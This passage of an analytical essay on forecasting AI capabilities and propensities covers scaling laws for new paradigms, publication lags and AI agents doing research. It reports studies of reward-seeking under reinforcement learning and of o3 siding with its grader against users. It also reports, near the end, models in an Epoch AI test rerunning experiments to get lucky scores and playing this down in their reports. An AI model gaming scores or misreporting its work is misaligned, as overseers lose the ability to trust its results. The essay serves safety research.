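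NeuNeu learned only from transformers, but it also made good forecasts for OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers. The logistic curves' error was about four times as large on OLMo-Hybrid and an older family of transformers as on new runs of familiar models. This result doesn't contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because the unfamiliar models also differed in their training data, which could explain much of the error.

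NeuNeu is limited as a warning system because the large run must already be under way. Its forecasts start when a fifth of the training is done, so they extrapolate by a factor of at most 5. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on multiple-choice and similar tasks, where a model picks an answer. They acknowledge that tasks where a model must produce something may scale differently, and breaking into a network is such a task.

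### What changes with a new paradigm

If only the architecture is new, the old relationship between loss and ability may still hold. A forecaster could fit a new scaling law to small runs, predict the loss of a large run, and look up what existing models with that loss can do. This would work only if the training data stayed the same and existing models had already reached the predicted loss.

Loss stops being a reliable guide to dangerous capabilities when the training data changes, even if the architecture stays the same. A model trained mainly on code could have the same loss on general text as an ordinary model but be much better at finding flaws in software.

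A new training signal probably also breaks the link between performance and ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared very different architectures, but all of them learned to predict the next token. Reasoning training improves a model's mathematics far beyond the level expected from its pretraining loss, and the uniform diffusion model also did better at school mathematics than expected from its high loss. In these cases researchers have to measure the link again, using systems of the new kind.

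Forecasts of dangerous capabilities need systems that can already do part of the dangerous task, because if every system tested fails completely, the results can't show when success will begin. It helps to break the task into steps that weaker systems sometimes complete.

### A ten-step intrusion

Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten steps, such as finding an exposed machine, guessing a password and copying files without setting off an alarm, and that failing any one step ruins the attempt. A system that completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, then succeeds with probability p^10.

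| Success per step | Full success | Average attempts per full success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 165 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 35 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3 |

When the success rate per step rises from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of completing the whole intrusion rises from 0.1 to 35 percent. An evaluator who tested the weaker system on 100 complete intrusions would have a 91 percent chance of seeing no successes. Testing each step separately would show that the system already succeeds half the time, and evaluators could track that rate as systems improve.

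If the ratio of failures to successes on each step falls as compute to the power of −0.4, as in the easy version of the game CoinRun, then ten times the compute raises the chance of completing every step from 0.1 to 3.5 percent, and a hundred times raises it to 23 percent. The exponent for a real intrusion could be quite different.

Small forecasting errors also grow. In the earlier logistic example, a loss 0.05 lower than predicted raised success from 50 to 73 percent. If each of the ten steps succeeded at that higher rate, the chance of completing all ten would be 4.4 percent instead of the predicted 0.1 percent.

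The formula can fail in either direction when its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the system completes nine of the ten steps 95 percent of the time and the tenth only 5 percent of the time. The average is 86 percent, from which the formula predicts full success 22 percent of the time, but the actual rate is 3 percent. The evaluator must therefore examine each step, especially the worst one. If the system's success rate on that step also reaches 95 percent, full success rises to 60 percent.

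Differences between targets have the opposite effect. If the system completes 90 percent of steps on half of all networks and 10 percent on the rest, its average is 50 percent. The formula then gives 0.1 percent, but the system would break into about 17 percent of all networks, and an attacker who knew which ones were weak could do even better. Allowing one retry at each step also raises the success rate per step from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of completing every step to 5.6 percent. These errors are more worrying for a safety forecast because they make the system look less dangerous than it is.

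### Forecasting what a system tends to do

The danger a system poses depends only partly on its abilities. A system that can break into networks is a threat if somebody tells it to do so, or if it does so unprompted. Whether it acts unprompted depends on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. Propensities also change during training, and a curve of loss or success rates doesn't measure them.

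*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a simple account of how training changes an AI's motivations. A pattern of thinking spreads during training to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces. How common it becomes also depends on how likely it was to begin with.

A calculation shows why this could be hard to notice. Suppose a system shows some trait in 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and each training update multiplies the odds of the trait by 1.01. After 500 updates the trait appears in 1.4 percent of attempts, and after 1,000 it appears in 68 percent. The percentage stays low for half the run, although the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line throughout. A forecaster could extend that line if the multiplier stayed constant, but would need many thousands of attempts to measure the trait at the start.

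*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, turns such reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed in every environment, so it can be reinforced more often than a trick that works in only one game.

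An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. The model sorts a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each approach improves with practice and carries over between environments. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage at the start, it takes over once training includes enough different environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes. This relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the toy model has a scaling law for the propensity to reason about reward.

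That law depends on strong assumptions listed in the post, such as that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does nothing to improve performance by reasoning about reward. One reader pointed out that arithmetic carries over between environments without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training could favour harmless general skills too. The post proposes testing the law by making reward-seeking more common in a language model, training it on different numbers of environments and checking whether a smaller initial push is enough when there are more environments.

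The Apollo framework has more support because its developers checked it across several reinforcement learning setups. But explaining why a trait spread in one run is easier than using small runs to predict what a much larger one will produce. The framework is also about reinforcement learning, so those checks don't show whether it would work for a paradigm with a different training signal.

Trends in propensities may not carry over even between similar systems. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in reinforcement learning sided more with what they believed their grader wanted when this conflicted with the wishes of users or developers. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a single attempt, made during a training course, and the two models may have had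 very different amounts of reinforcement learning. Still, a forecaster who had studied only one of the models would have made the wrong prediction about the other.

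## Brain-like, program-synthesis and neurosymbolic systems

Nearly every scaling law so far comes from neural networks trained by gradient descent. Some designs depart from this approach. Brain-like systems copy features of biological brains, program-synthesis systems search for a program that solves a given problem, and neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with software that follows exact rules. Researchers have measured scaling laws for several of these, but mostly for systems that rely heavily on an ordinary trained network.

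Most systems called "brain-like" borrow one feature of the brain, such as neurons that communicate in pulses, but learn the same way as other neural networks. An AI that also learned the way the brain does would be a much bigger departure from current AI, and nobody has built one that works at scale.

### Spiking language models

In an ordinary network, each unit passes on a number. In a spiking network, inputs build up a voltage in each unit, and the voltage slowly leaks away. The unit sends a spike and resets only when the voltage reaches a threshold, so suitable chips can save energy by skipping the silent units. Spikes make gradient descent difficult, because a small change to a connection usually has no effect and occasionally adds a whole spike. Researchers therefore replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve when they calculate the gradient.

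Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, ran an IsoFLOP sweep at four budgets from 3×10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They built their models on RWKV, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The best model size grew as C^0.56, where C is training compute, close to the exponent of 0.49 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for transformers. They then trained a model with 10^20 FLOP, ten times the largest budget in the fit. The model reached a loss of 2.76 against a predicted 2.74, which is the loss the curve predicts for about 13 percent less compute. The forecasting procedure therefore worked on a spiking network, at least for a tenfold increase in compute.

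The exponent is less certain than the forecast. It is 0.56 when counting all parameters, but 0.75 when leaving out the two matrices that store the vocabulary, which make up 15 to 67 percent of these small models. Pearce and Song found that the same counting problem explains much of the Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute. The exponent also changes with the number of budgets in the fit, from 0.45 with two to 0.54 with three.

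Saunders and colleagues repeated the sweep with transformers and a non-spiking RWKV. Switching from a transformer to RWKV raised the loss by about 0.16 at every budget. Spiking raised it further, and they report that this second increase shrank steadily from 0.34 to 0.23 as compute grew. But the paper gives two different sets of losses for the spiking models at the middle budgets, and the trend depends on which set is used.

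| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer loss | Non-spiking RWKV loss | Reported cost of spiking | Cost using the minima of the fitted parabolas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| 10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 0.305 | 0.264 |
| 3×10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| 10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 0.225 | 0.227 |

The last column is more credible. At the middle budgets, the reported penalties for spiking are based on losses of 3.482 and 3.296, which can't be the lowest achievable because the best individual runs reached 3.441 and 3.256. With the fitted minima, the penalty stopped falling after 3×10^18 FLOP, which leaves little reason to expect spiking models to catch up at larger scale.

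At 10^19 FLOP, the spiking model's loss was about 3.06. Interpolating between the transformer results suggests that a transformer could reach the same loss with about 7×10^17 FLOP, a fourteenth as much. As with diffusion language models, this gap is for an early design and may shrink. Skipping silent units would close only part of it, because about 36 percent of the units fire in well-trained models.

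### Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the company Pathway that borrows more from the brain. The model consists of many simple units that interact locally, and only about 5 percent of them are active at a time. As it reads, connections between units that are active together grow stronger, as in Hebbian learning, a classic theory of how brains learn. These changes serve as its working memory. It learns its permanent parameters through ordinary gradient descent.

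On a translation task, one version of the model matched a GPT-type transformer at every size tested, and the overall comparison covered models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Kosowski and colleagues call this "Transformer-like" scaling. But they plotted loss against parameter count, and their model uses the same parameters in every layer. With ten layers, it can use each parameter about ten times per token, so matching a transformer of the same size doesn't mean matching it for the same compute. The result is good evidence that the design improves with size, but unlike the 10^20 FLOP spiking run, it doesn't test a forecast.

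### Learning rules closer to the brain's

Both designs rely on backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the corrections in gradient descent. It sends the error at the output back through the layers, using the same connection strengths as the forward pass. Brains probably can't do this, because their forward and backward pathways are physically separate.

In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) review alternatives to backpropagation and find that architectures have become much more varied while training methods have changed little. The alternatives that perform well on large tasks still send an error signal backward in some form. One of them, Weight Mirror, learns a separate set of backward connections. It mislabelled 23.4 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 22.9 percent for backpropagation. Results are much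 worse when each layer learns from its own local measure of success. One such method, Forward-Forward, labelled at best 26 percent of images correctly, compared with 76 percent for a standard network. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on the full ImageNet test or in a GPT-class language model.

Direct feedback alignment, one alternative to backpropagation, has a measured scaling law. It sends the final error straight to each layer through fixed random connections, which works because the forward connections gradually adjust until the random signal becomes a useful correction. In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) used it to train transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters and compared them with transformers trained by backpropagation on the same text. Loss followed a power law with both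 methods, with an exponent of −0.040 for feedback alignment and −0.071 for backpropagation. Ten times the compute cut the loss by 9 percent with feedback alignment and 15 percent with backpropagation.

Feedback alignment did worse at every budget and fell further behind as compute grew, even when Filipovich and colleagues assumed that calculating and applying the corrections took no compute. They did not explore learning-rate schedules thoroughly, so the exponents may be somewhat off, but the gap was large. The data were the same and the architecture was nearly the same, so the result also shows that the exponent depends on the training method. A forecaster who assumed the usual exponent would have been far too optimistic about feedback alignment.

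### Byrnes's argument

These results provide little evidence about an AI that learned as efficiently as a brain. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of such systems, thinks one could be developed suddenly. In his 2025 post *Foom and doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated across the brain. Its design has to fit in the genome along with the plans for the rest of the body, and it changed little after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet the same design allowed humans to learn to farm, do science and build rockets. He concludes that there is a powerful algorithm nobody has found yet, and that it could be simple despite decades of failed attempts to find it.

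He estimates that this algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Based on his figure of 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, that is 2×10^22 FLOP, only about seven times the largest budget in the Chinchilla sweep. He also expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new approach's first impressive result to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

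Byrnes bases this second estimate on a contrast with language models, which become useful quickly by imitating human text but, in his view, struggle to go far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go from self-play. Byrnes thinks any obstacle to superintelligence would also stop such a system from doing impressive work, so it would look like a minor research topic until most of those obstacles were gone.

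A scaling law would be of limited use in this scenario, because it describes how one design's performance changes with more resources, whereas Byrnes expects the jump to come from completing the design. Small runs of the finished algorithm could be very informative and would need little compute, but runs of a version that lacked an essential part would measure a different system.

### Replies to Byrnes

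Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker version of any new paradigm should come first. Developers would probably have an inefficient version that needed a huge cluster well before they had one that could run on a gaming computer. He expects the cluster version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single consumer chip. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual.

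Greenblatt also questioned how quickly AlphaZero passed human players. He estimated that ten times the compute improved its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill, so going from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI systems approaching the best humans, he expects a slower rate of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the full improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times the compute, which would leave room for a series of increasingly capable systems.

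Byrnes answered that imitation would hinder a brain-like learner, because people do not learn by automatically repeating what they hear. He compared today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played fairly well but had little to do with what replaced them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies that language models will already be doing a large share of human work when the new paradigm arrives.

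Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, each component of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. There might be 20 such components, each hard to discover, and each discovery would make AI somewhat better. The reply was that researchers may not find the components in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

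Others doubted that the cortex is the missing ingredient. One reader who had modelled deeper brain regions suggested that human-level AI might be "extra stuff stapled to an LLM". In that case, forecasters could keep the language model fixed and study the addition, as they do with reasoning training. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years mostly because developers had to scale up, whereas developers of a new paradigm would already have today's data centres. They could go straight from a promising prototype to a very large run, skipping the sizes in between.

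Greenblatt's claim that weak versions will come first seems more likely than not, because most of the methods with a known history started out inefficient. Early versions still might not provide a warning if they did so badly against language models that few people measured how they improved. Much of Byrnes's compute estimate rests on his judgement of what the brain computes, which no current experiment can check. The search does have funding, though. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes researchers such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who favour loosely brain-inspired designs that could learn from less experience.

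### Why blind program search is so expensive

Program synthesis searches for a program that matches given examples of what it should do. The simplest method is to try programs at random. With 10 possible instructions, there are 10^n programs of length n, so each instruction added to the program makes the search ten times as long. At a million tries per second, finding a particular 10-instruction program takes about three hours on average, and a 15-instruction program takes about 32 years.

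A neural network can guide the search for a program by learning which instructions are likely to come next. If it gives the right instruction a probability q at each step, it produces a correct program of n instructions with probability q^n and needs (1/q)^n tries on average.

| Program length | Random search (q = 0.1) | Guided search (q = 0.5) | Guided search (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 tries | 32 | 1.7 |
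| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 10^15 | 32,768 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 10^20 | About 1 million | 8.2 |

The number of tries still grows exponentially with program length, but a good guide slows the growth enough to make the search manageable. The guide's quality is closely related to pretraining loss. If each instruction is one token and the guide gives each correct instruction probability q, the average loss per token on the right program is −ln q, which is 0.69 for q = 0.5. Halving that loss reduces the number of tries to its square root, so a 20-instruction program takes about 1,000 tries instead of a million.

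Exponential search can produce a smooth power law when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose that half of all problems need more than one instruction, a quarter need more than two, and so on. Random search needs ten times the compute to reach one more instruction, which halves the share of unsolved problems. That share falls roughly as C^−0.30, where C is the compute used on each problem. With a guide at q = 0.5, reaching one more instruction only doubles the compute, and the unsolved share falls as C^−1.

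In this example, a better guide changes the exponent, so a curve fitted with one guide would not predict results with another. The power law also depends on the mix of problems. If every problem needed a 15-instruction program, random search would solve almost nothing before about 10^15 tries.

### Measured laws for formulas and puzzles

Symbolic regression is a form of program synthesis that looks for a formula to explain a table of numbers. *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression* (Otte, Franke and colleagues, 2025) used formulas with two variables, four operations that act on one expression (such as sine) and four that combine two (such as addition). This gives 24 formulas with one level of operations, 2,784 with two and about 32 million with three, before removing duplicates. A fourth level would give about 4 quadrillion.

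Otte and colleagues trained transformers with 6.5 million to 93 million parameters to predict the formula behind 64 data points. For each test problem, they sampled 128 formulas and kept the one that fitted the data best. The share of formulas recovered exactly rose from about 3 percent to 60 percent as training compute increased by three orders of magnitude, roughly following a power law. The fitted curve implies 80 percent at 3.8×10^21 FLOP, but they did not test this.

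This is a real scaling law, but only for a narrow version of program synthesis. The test formulas came from the same set of 100,000 basic forms as the training formulas, with new constants and data. The networks could therefore do well by recognising a familiar form, and might do much worse on one they had never seen.

Systems that build up a collection of equations by themselves may be harder to forecast. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) predicts that such a collection grows as a power law at first and then saturates at a size that depends on the subject area. If so, short runs would show only the power law, and a fit from one area would fail in another. The experiments included hundreds of runs of 30 rounds but only five runs of 500 rounds, so there is much less evidence about long-term growth.

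ARC-AGI tests a related ability with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and scored 45 percent on the first version of the test and 8 percent on the harder second version. The model refines a draft answer rather than writing out a program. It starts with the draft and some internal notes, and in each of up to 16 rounds it repeatedly updates the notes and then uses them to revise the answer.

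The number of rounds, a natural candidate for a scaling variable, has little effect once training is over. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that one trained model solved 38.25 percent of puzzles after the first round and 40.5 percent after the last. Running it for more rounds than in training brought no improvement. Parameter count is also a poor scaling variable, because a 7-million-parameter model can use much more compute than its size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such a model applies its few layers many times, and that the ARC procedure runs it on many transformed copies of each puzzle and combines the answers by voting. These results show that a small network can do well on a specialised test, but they don't give a curve for forecasting a larger, more general network.

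### Repeated sampling

The clearest law for search comes from asking a language model the same question many times. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the sampled answers is correct. It kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. For mathematics problems, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the relationship as

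−log(coverage) = a·k^(−b)

where k is the number of samples per problem, and a and b are fitted constants. As k grows, coverage approaches 100 percent and the left side approaches zero.

On a set of real software bugs, 250 samples raised the share that one model could fix from 15.9 to 56 percent. If these problems follow the same formula, b is about 0.21, and 2,500 samples would raise the share to about 70 percent.

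For a single problem, the chance that all k samples fail decreases exponentially with k. The average failure rate over many problems can decrease much more slowly, because the model solves the easy problems early and only occasionally solves one of the hardest as k grows. The regular trend can come from averaging over problems that vary widely in difficulty, as in the theories of smooth loss curves.

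### When a network proposes and software checks

Coverage is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. In a common type of neurosymbolic system, a neural network proposes solutions and symbolic software checks them, for example by verifying every step of a mathematical proof or running a program on test cases. The checker doesn't need to learn or grow. Performance improves because the network makes better proposals or more of them.

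Brown and colleagues found that higher coverage directly improved results in coding and formal proofs, where software can check the answers. For problems without such a checker, they tried choosing the most common answer or using another model to score the answers. The gains from both methods levelled off after several hundred samples, even though the correct answer was often among them.

Suppose a network gives the correct answer 1 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 5 percent of the time. With a perfect checker, 100 samples give a 63 percent chance of success and 500 give more than 99 percent. If the answer is instead chosen by majority vote, more samples make that wrong answer more likely to win. The scaling curve therefore depends on both the network and the checker, and a forecaster can't apply it to a subject where no checker exists.

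Checking partial solutions can help even more. If the network gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it needs about a million attempts on average to produce a complete solution. If the checker could confirm that each step was right before the network moved on, the network would need only about 40 attempts at single steps on average. Real proof checkers can't fully do this, because a step can be logically valid without leading towards the theorem, but breaking a proof into smaller results that can be checked separately gives part of the gain. Someone who extrapolated only from complete attempts would badly underestimate a system that gained this ability.

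Errors in the checker limit what more sampling can achieve. Suppose 1 proposal in 10,000 is correct and the checker wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will accept about ten wrong solutions for every correct one, however many the network proposes. If training raises the network's success rate to 1 in 100, the checker will accept about ten correct solutions for every wrong one. Formal proof checkers rarely make such errors, but a faulty program can easily pass an incomplete set of tests. In coding, measured coverage can therefore rise along a smooth curve while most of the newly accepted programs are wrong.

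## How long it takes for a new method's scaling law to be published

Even a simple, accurate scaling law is no warning to the public until someone measures and publishes it. The optimistic argument depends on this happening quickly. One way to check is to measure the publication lag, the time from a method's first convincing demonstration to its first public scaling law.

Two later dates also matter: when researchers first test the law on a run larger than any they used to fit it, and when the law first gets a major correction, meaning a change to the law's form or to a conclusion that developers relied on. Anyone who acts on the law before these dates is relying on a curve that may be badly wrong.

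| Method | First demonstration | First public law | Lag in months | First major correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models | June 2017 | September 2019 | 27 | March 2022 |
| Vision transformers | October 2020 | June 2021 | 8 | – |
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | February 2022 | 61 | February 2024 |
| Image diffusion | June 2020 | October 2024 | 52 | June 2025 |
| Masked diffusion language models | July 2021 | October 2024 | 39 | December 2025 |
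| AlphaZero-style play | December 2017 | April 2021 | 40 | – |
| Reasoning training | September 2024 | October 2025 | 13 | – |

A dash means later studies have extended or questioned the first law without clearly replacing it. The median lag is 39 months.

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) fitted a scaling law to a transformer with up to 41 million parameters. The core of their formula had the same form as the Chinchilla formula, published two and a half years later. Most accounts instead date the first transformer law to January 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published theirs. Using that date would raise the transformer lag to 31 months and leave the median unchanged.

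### How the choice of dates changes the lag

Several results could count as the first scaling law for image diffusion. The method's debut was *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which reported better image quality than most earlier systems on a standard set of small pictures. Eight months later, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) plotted the results of four model sizes against training compute. Image quality roughly followed a power law, but the researchers called the result preliminary. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Li et al., 2024) then published formulas for how well pictures match their captions. The table uses the law that Liang and colleagues submitted on 10 October 2024, because it came from a full IsoFLOP sweep and predicted the result of a much larger run. Counting the preliminary result instead would cut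 the lag for image diffusion from 52 months to 8 and the median from 39 to 27.

The starting date matters even more. A method often exists for years before anyone shows that it can compete at scale, and one could argue for measuring the delay from that demonstration.

| Method | Later starting point | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models | OpenAI's first GPT model, June 2018 | 15 |
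| Vision transformers | Unchanged | 8 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Google's Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 13 |
| Image diffusion | First diffusion transformer, December 2022 | 22 |
| Masked diffusion language models | A text diffusion model that rivalled GPT-2, October 2023 | 12 |
| AlphaZero-style play | Unchanged | 40 |
| Reasoning training | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 9 |

The median falls to 13 months with these dates, some of which are arguably fairer. For example, Liang and colleagues' law is specifically for diffusion transformers, the design in Peebles (2023), *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, so nobody could have fitted it in 2020.

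But a short lag doesn't necessarily give early warning, because it may be counted from a point when the method is already large. The Switch Transformer had up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the first mixture-of-experts scaling law came out a year after it. Stable Diffusion had been public for two years when Liang and colleagues published their scaling law. AlphaZero was already far better than any human at chess and Go when DeepMind announced it. In reasoning training, OpenAI had scaled up from o1 to o3 six months before Khatri and colleagues published their curves. Among these methods, language models are the clearest case where the law came first, because Kaplan and colleagues published theirs four months before GPT-3 appeared.

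### From the first law to a reliable one

Some scaling laws were published together with a serious test on larger runs. Rosenfeld and colleagues predicted the error of their largest models from models with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and were typically within 5 percent. Liang and colleagues also included a test on a larger run. For masked diffusion, the equivalent test came 14 months after the first law, when von Rütte and colleagues trained models well beyond the range they had fitted. Scaling laws for reasoning training have been only partly tested in this way, because researchers have mostly extended runs already under way or used only slightly larger models.

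The four corrections in the table came 8 to 26 months after the laws they corrected, with a median of 19 months. For transformers, the count starts from the January 2020 law that Hoffmann and colleagues overturned. The median time from a method's first demonstration to the correction was almost five years.

The correction for image diffusion was fairly simple. Even an ideal model cannot remove noise perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero, which Liang and colleagues' power law left out. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimated the floor and applied the power law only to the loss above it. The correction matters most for long extrapolations, so it does not invalidate Liang and colleagues' successful prediction.

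Researchers corrected the scaling law for masked diffusion several times. Nie and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that improvements to the model, data and software could narrow the 16-fold compute gap. In December 2025, von Rütte and colleagues refitted the law with better-tuned settings. By February 2026, Sahoo and colleagues had reported a compute multiple of about 14, using a less noisy training loss and a somewhat different network. *DUEL* (2026) supplied the exact likelihood score in March, and Wang and colleagues published their lower multiples in October. For most of those two years, anyone relying on the published law would have overestimated how far behind the method was.

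### What holds a scaling law up

Lack of interest explains much of the delay. Researchers had little reason to study how mixture-of-experts language models scale until large developers wanted to build them. Vision transformers had the shortest delay. All four researchers who published the first scaling law for vision transformers had also helped to invent them, and already had the code, the data and a reason to train bigger models.

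Researchers often become interested in a method's scaling law when training gets expensive. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) cites the high cost of training as the reason to work out the best model size and settings in advance. It came out a month after Liang and colleagues' paper, when image and video generation had become a large business. If researchers fit laws mainly when large runs become expensive enough to need planning, the laws will tend to appear after scaling has begun. This is a serious problem for early warning, since small prototypes may exist for years without anyone measuring how they scale.

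The measurements can also take a great deal of compute. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 GPU-hours on some of Nvidia's newest chips, and Khatri and colleagues note that most academic researchers are shut out because work on reasoning training relies on large experiments. Shrinking the problem, as Jones did in Hex, avoids much of this computation, but it is a useful substitute only if the smaller version still tests the same ability.

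An unstable training recipe can also delay a scaling law. Before ScaleRL, most studies of reasoning training proposed individual fixes or described how a company had trained one model. Many of these recipes broke down in long runs, so a law fitted to them would have applied to a method that developers were about to replace.

Sometimes researchers don't know which measure of performance to plot against compute. In early image diffusion, the two obvious choices, image quality and likelihood (the probability a model gives to real pictures), disagreed. The 2021 study trained one model mainly for image quality and another directly for likelihood. The second model had a slightly better likelihood score, 3.53 against 3.57 bits per dimension, but a much worse FID, 40.1 against 19.2. FID measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better for both scores. Likelihood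 also followed a power law less cleanly than FID as compute grew. A forecaster in 2021 could therefore have fitted a curve to image quality and still not known whether to trust it. Liang and colleagues later found that training loss, loss on separate pictures and two estimates of likelihood all followed similar trends, and that FID improved predictably with compute.

A new paradigm could face all these obstacles at once. A brain-like learner, for example, might interest few developers, need a new training recipe and have no obvious equivalent of pretraining loss.

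### Whether the lag is getting shorter

The median lag is 40 months for the three methods that appeared in 2017 and 26 months for the four that appeared from 2020 onwards. This drop may not be a trend, because there are only seven cases and the newer group ranges from 8 months to 52. The two short lags in that group come from vision transformers at Google and reasoning training at Meta, where well-funded teams were studying something their employers badly wanted to scale. The two diffusion methods, which had less of this support early on, took more than three years each.

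The table is also biased towards short lags for recent methods, because it includes a method only once its scaling law has been published. Suppose three methods had appeared in September 2024, with eventual lags of 13, 39 and 61 months. By December 2026 only the first would have a published law, and a reader could easily conclude that lags had fallen to about a year. The later starting points give no clear trend either. Leaving out AlphaZero, the lags in order of starting date are 15, 8, 13, 22, 12 and 9 months.

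There is still reason to expect somewhat shorter delays, because researchers now know the procedure, have seen its common mistakes and can reuse each other's code. If major developers care about a new method, a first scaling law within about a year seems a reasonable guess. For methods they ignore, past cases give no reason to expect one in less than several years.

### Whether AI researchers will shorten it

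AI systems can already do part of the work. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI agent systems the results of small experiments and asked them to predict the results of larger ones. Each attempt took at most an hour. Predictions were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average of the true results. When given all the small experiments, the systems had median scores between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law. This comparison favors the agents because Meng and colleagues deliberately chose 30 problems on which the standard law did poorly.

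The agents did much worse when they had to choose the experiments. Meng and colleagues gave them a priced list of past training runs and revealed each result only when an agent paid for it. Median scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of attempts that produced no usable law or did no better than guessing the average rose from 11 to 32 percent. Agents that bought every experiment did about as well as before, so the problem was what the others chose to buy. They preferred cheap runs, which often left out the conditions needed to see how the curve behaved at larger scale. Spending more was not enough to fix this. Claude Opus 5.5, the best system, typically spent 4 percent of the full list's cost, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent 35 percent and scored slightly lower.

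Even this test skipped the slowest steps, because somebody had already built the systems, made them stable and decided what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the process. It gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and had the papers' original authors review the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and neither had used half of its model budget. Giving up on an idea after poor results in a small test would hide a method that only works at scale. However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

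*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The better result achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs to get better scores by chance, and played this down or left it out of their reports. In a scaling study, this would improve the results of small runs the most, because they take the least compute to repeat. The curve would then look too flat, and the forecast for a large run would be too low.

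These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR. Scaling studies may also be easier to automate than most research, because a computer can check a forecast against a held-out run, although it is harder to check whether the chosen measure reflects real ability.

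Faster researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on chips. OpenRSI, a project that builds research tasks for AI agents, lists a scaling task that uses models of 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters and takes 18,432 GPU-hours per attempt, or 12 days on 64 GPUs, however quickly the agent writes the code. If a study takes six months of engineering and six months of waiting for chips and deciding what to measure, making the engineering ten times faster would cut the total from 12 months to 6.6.

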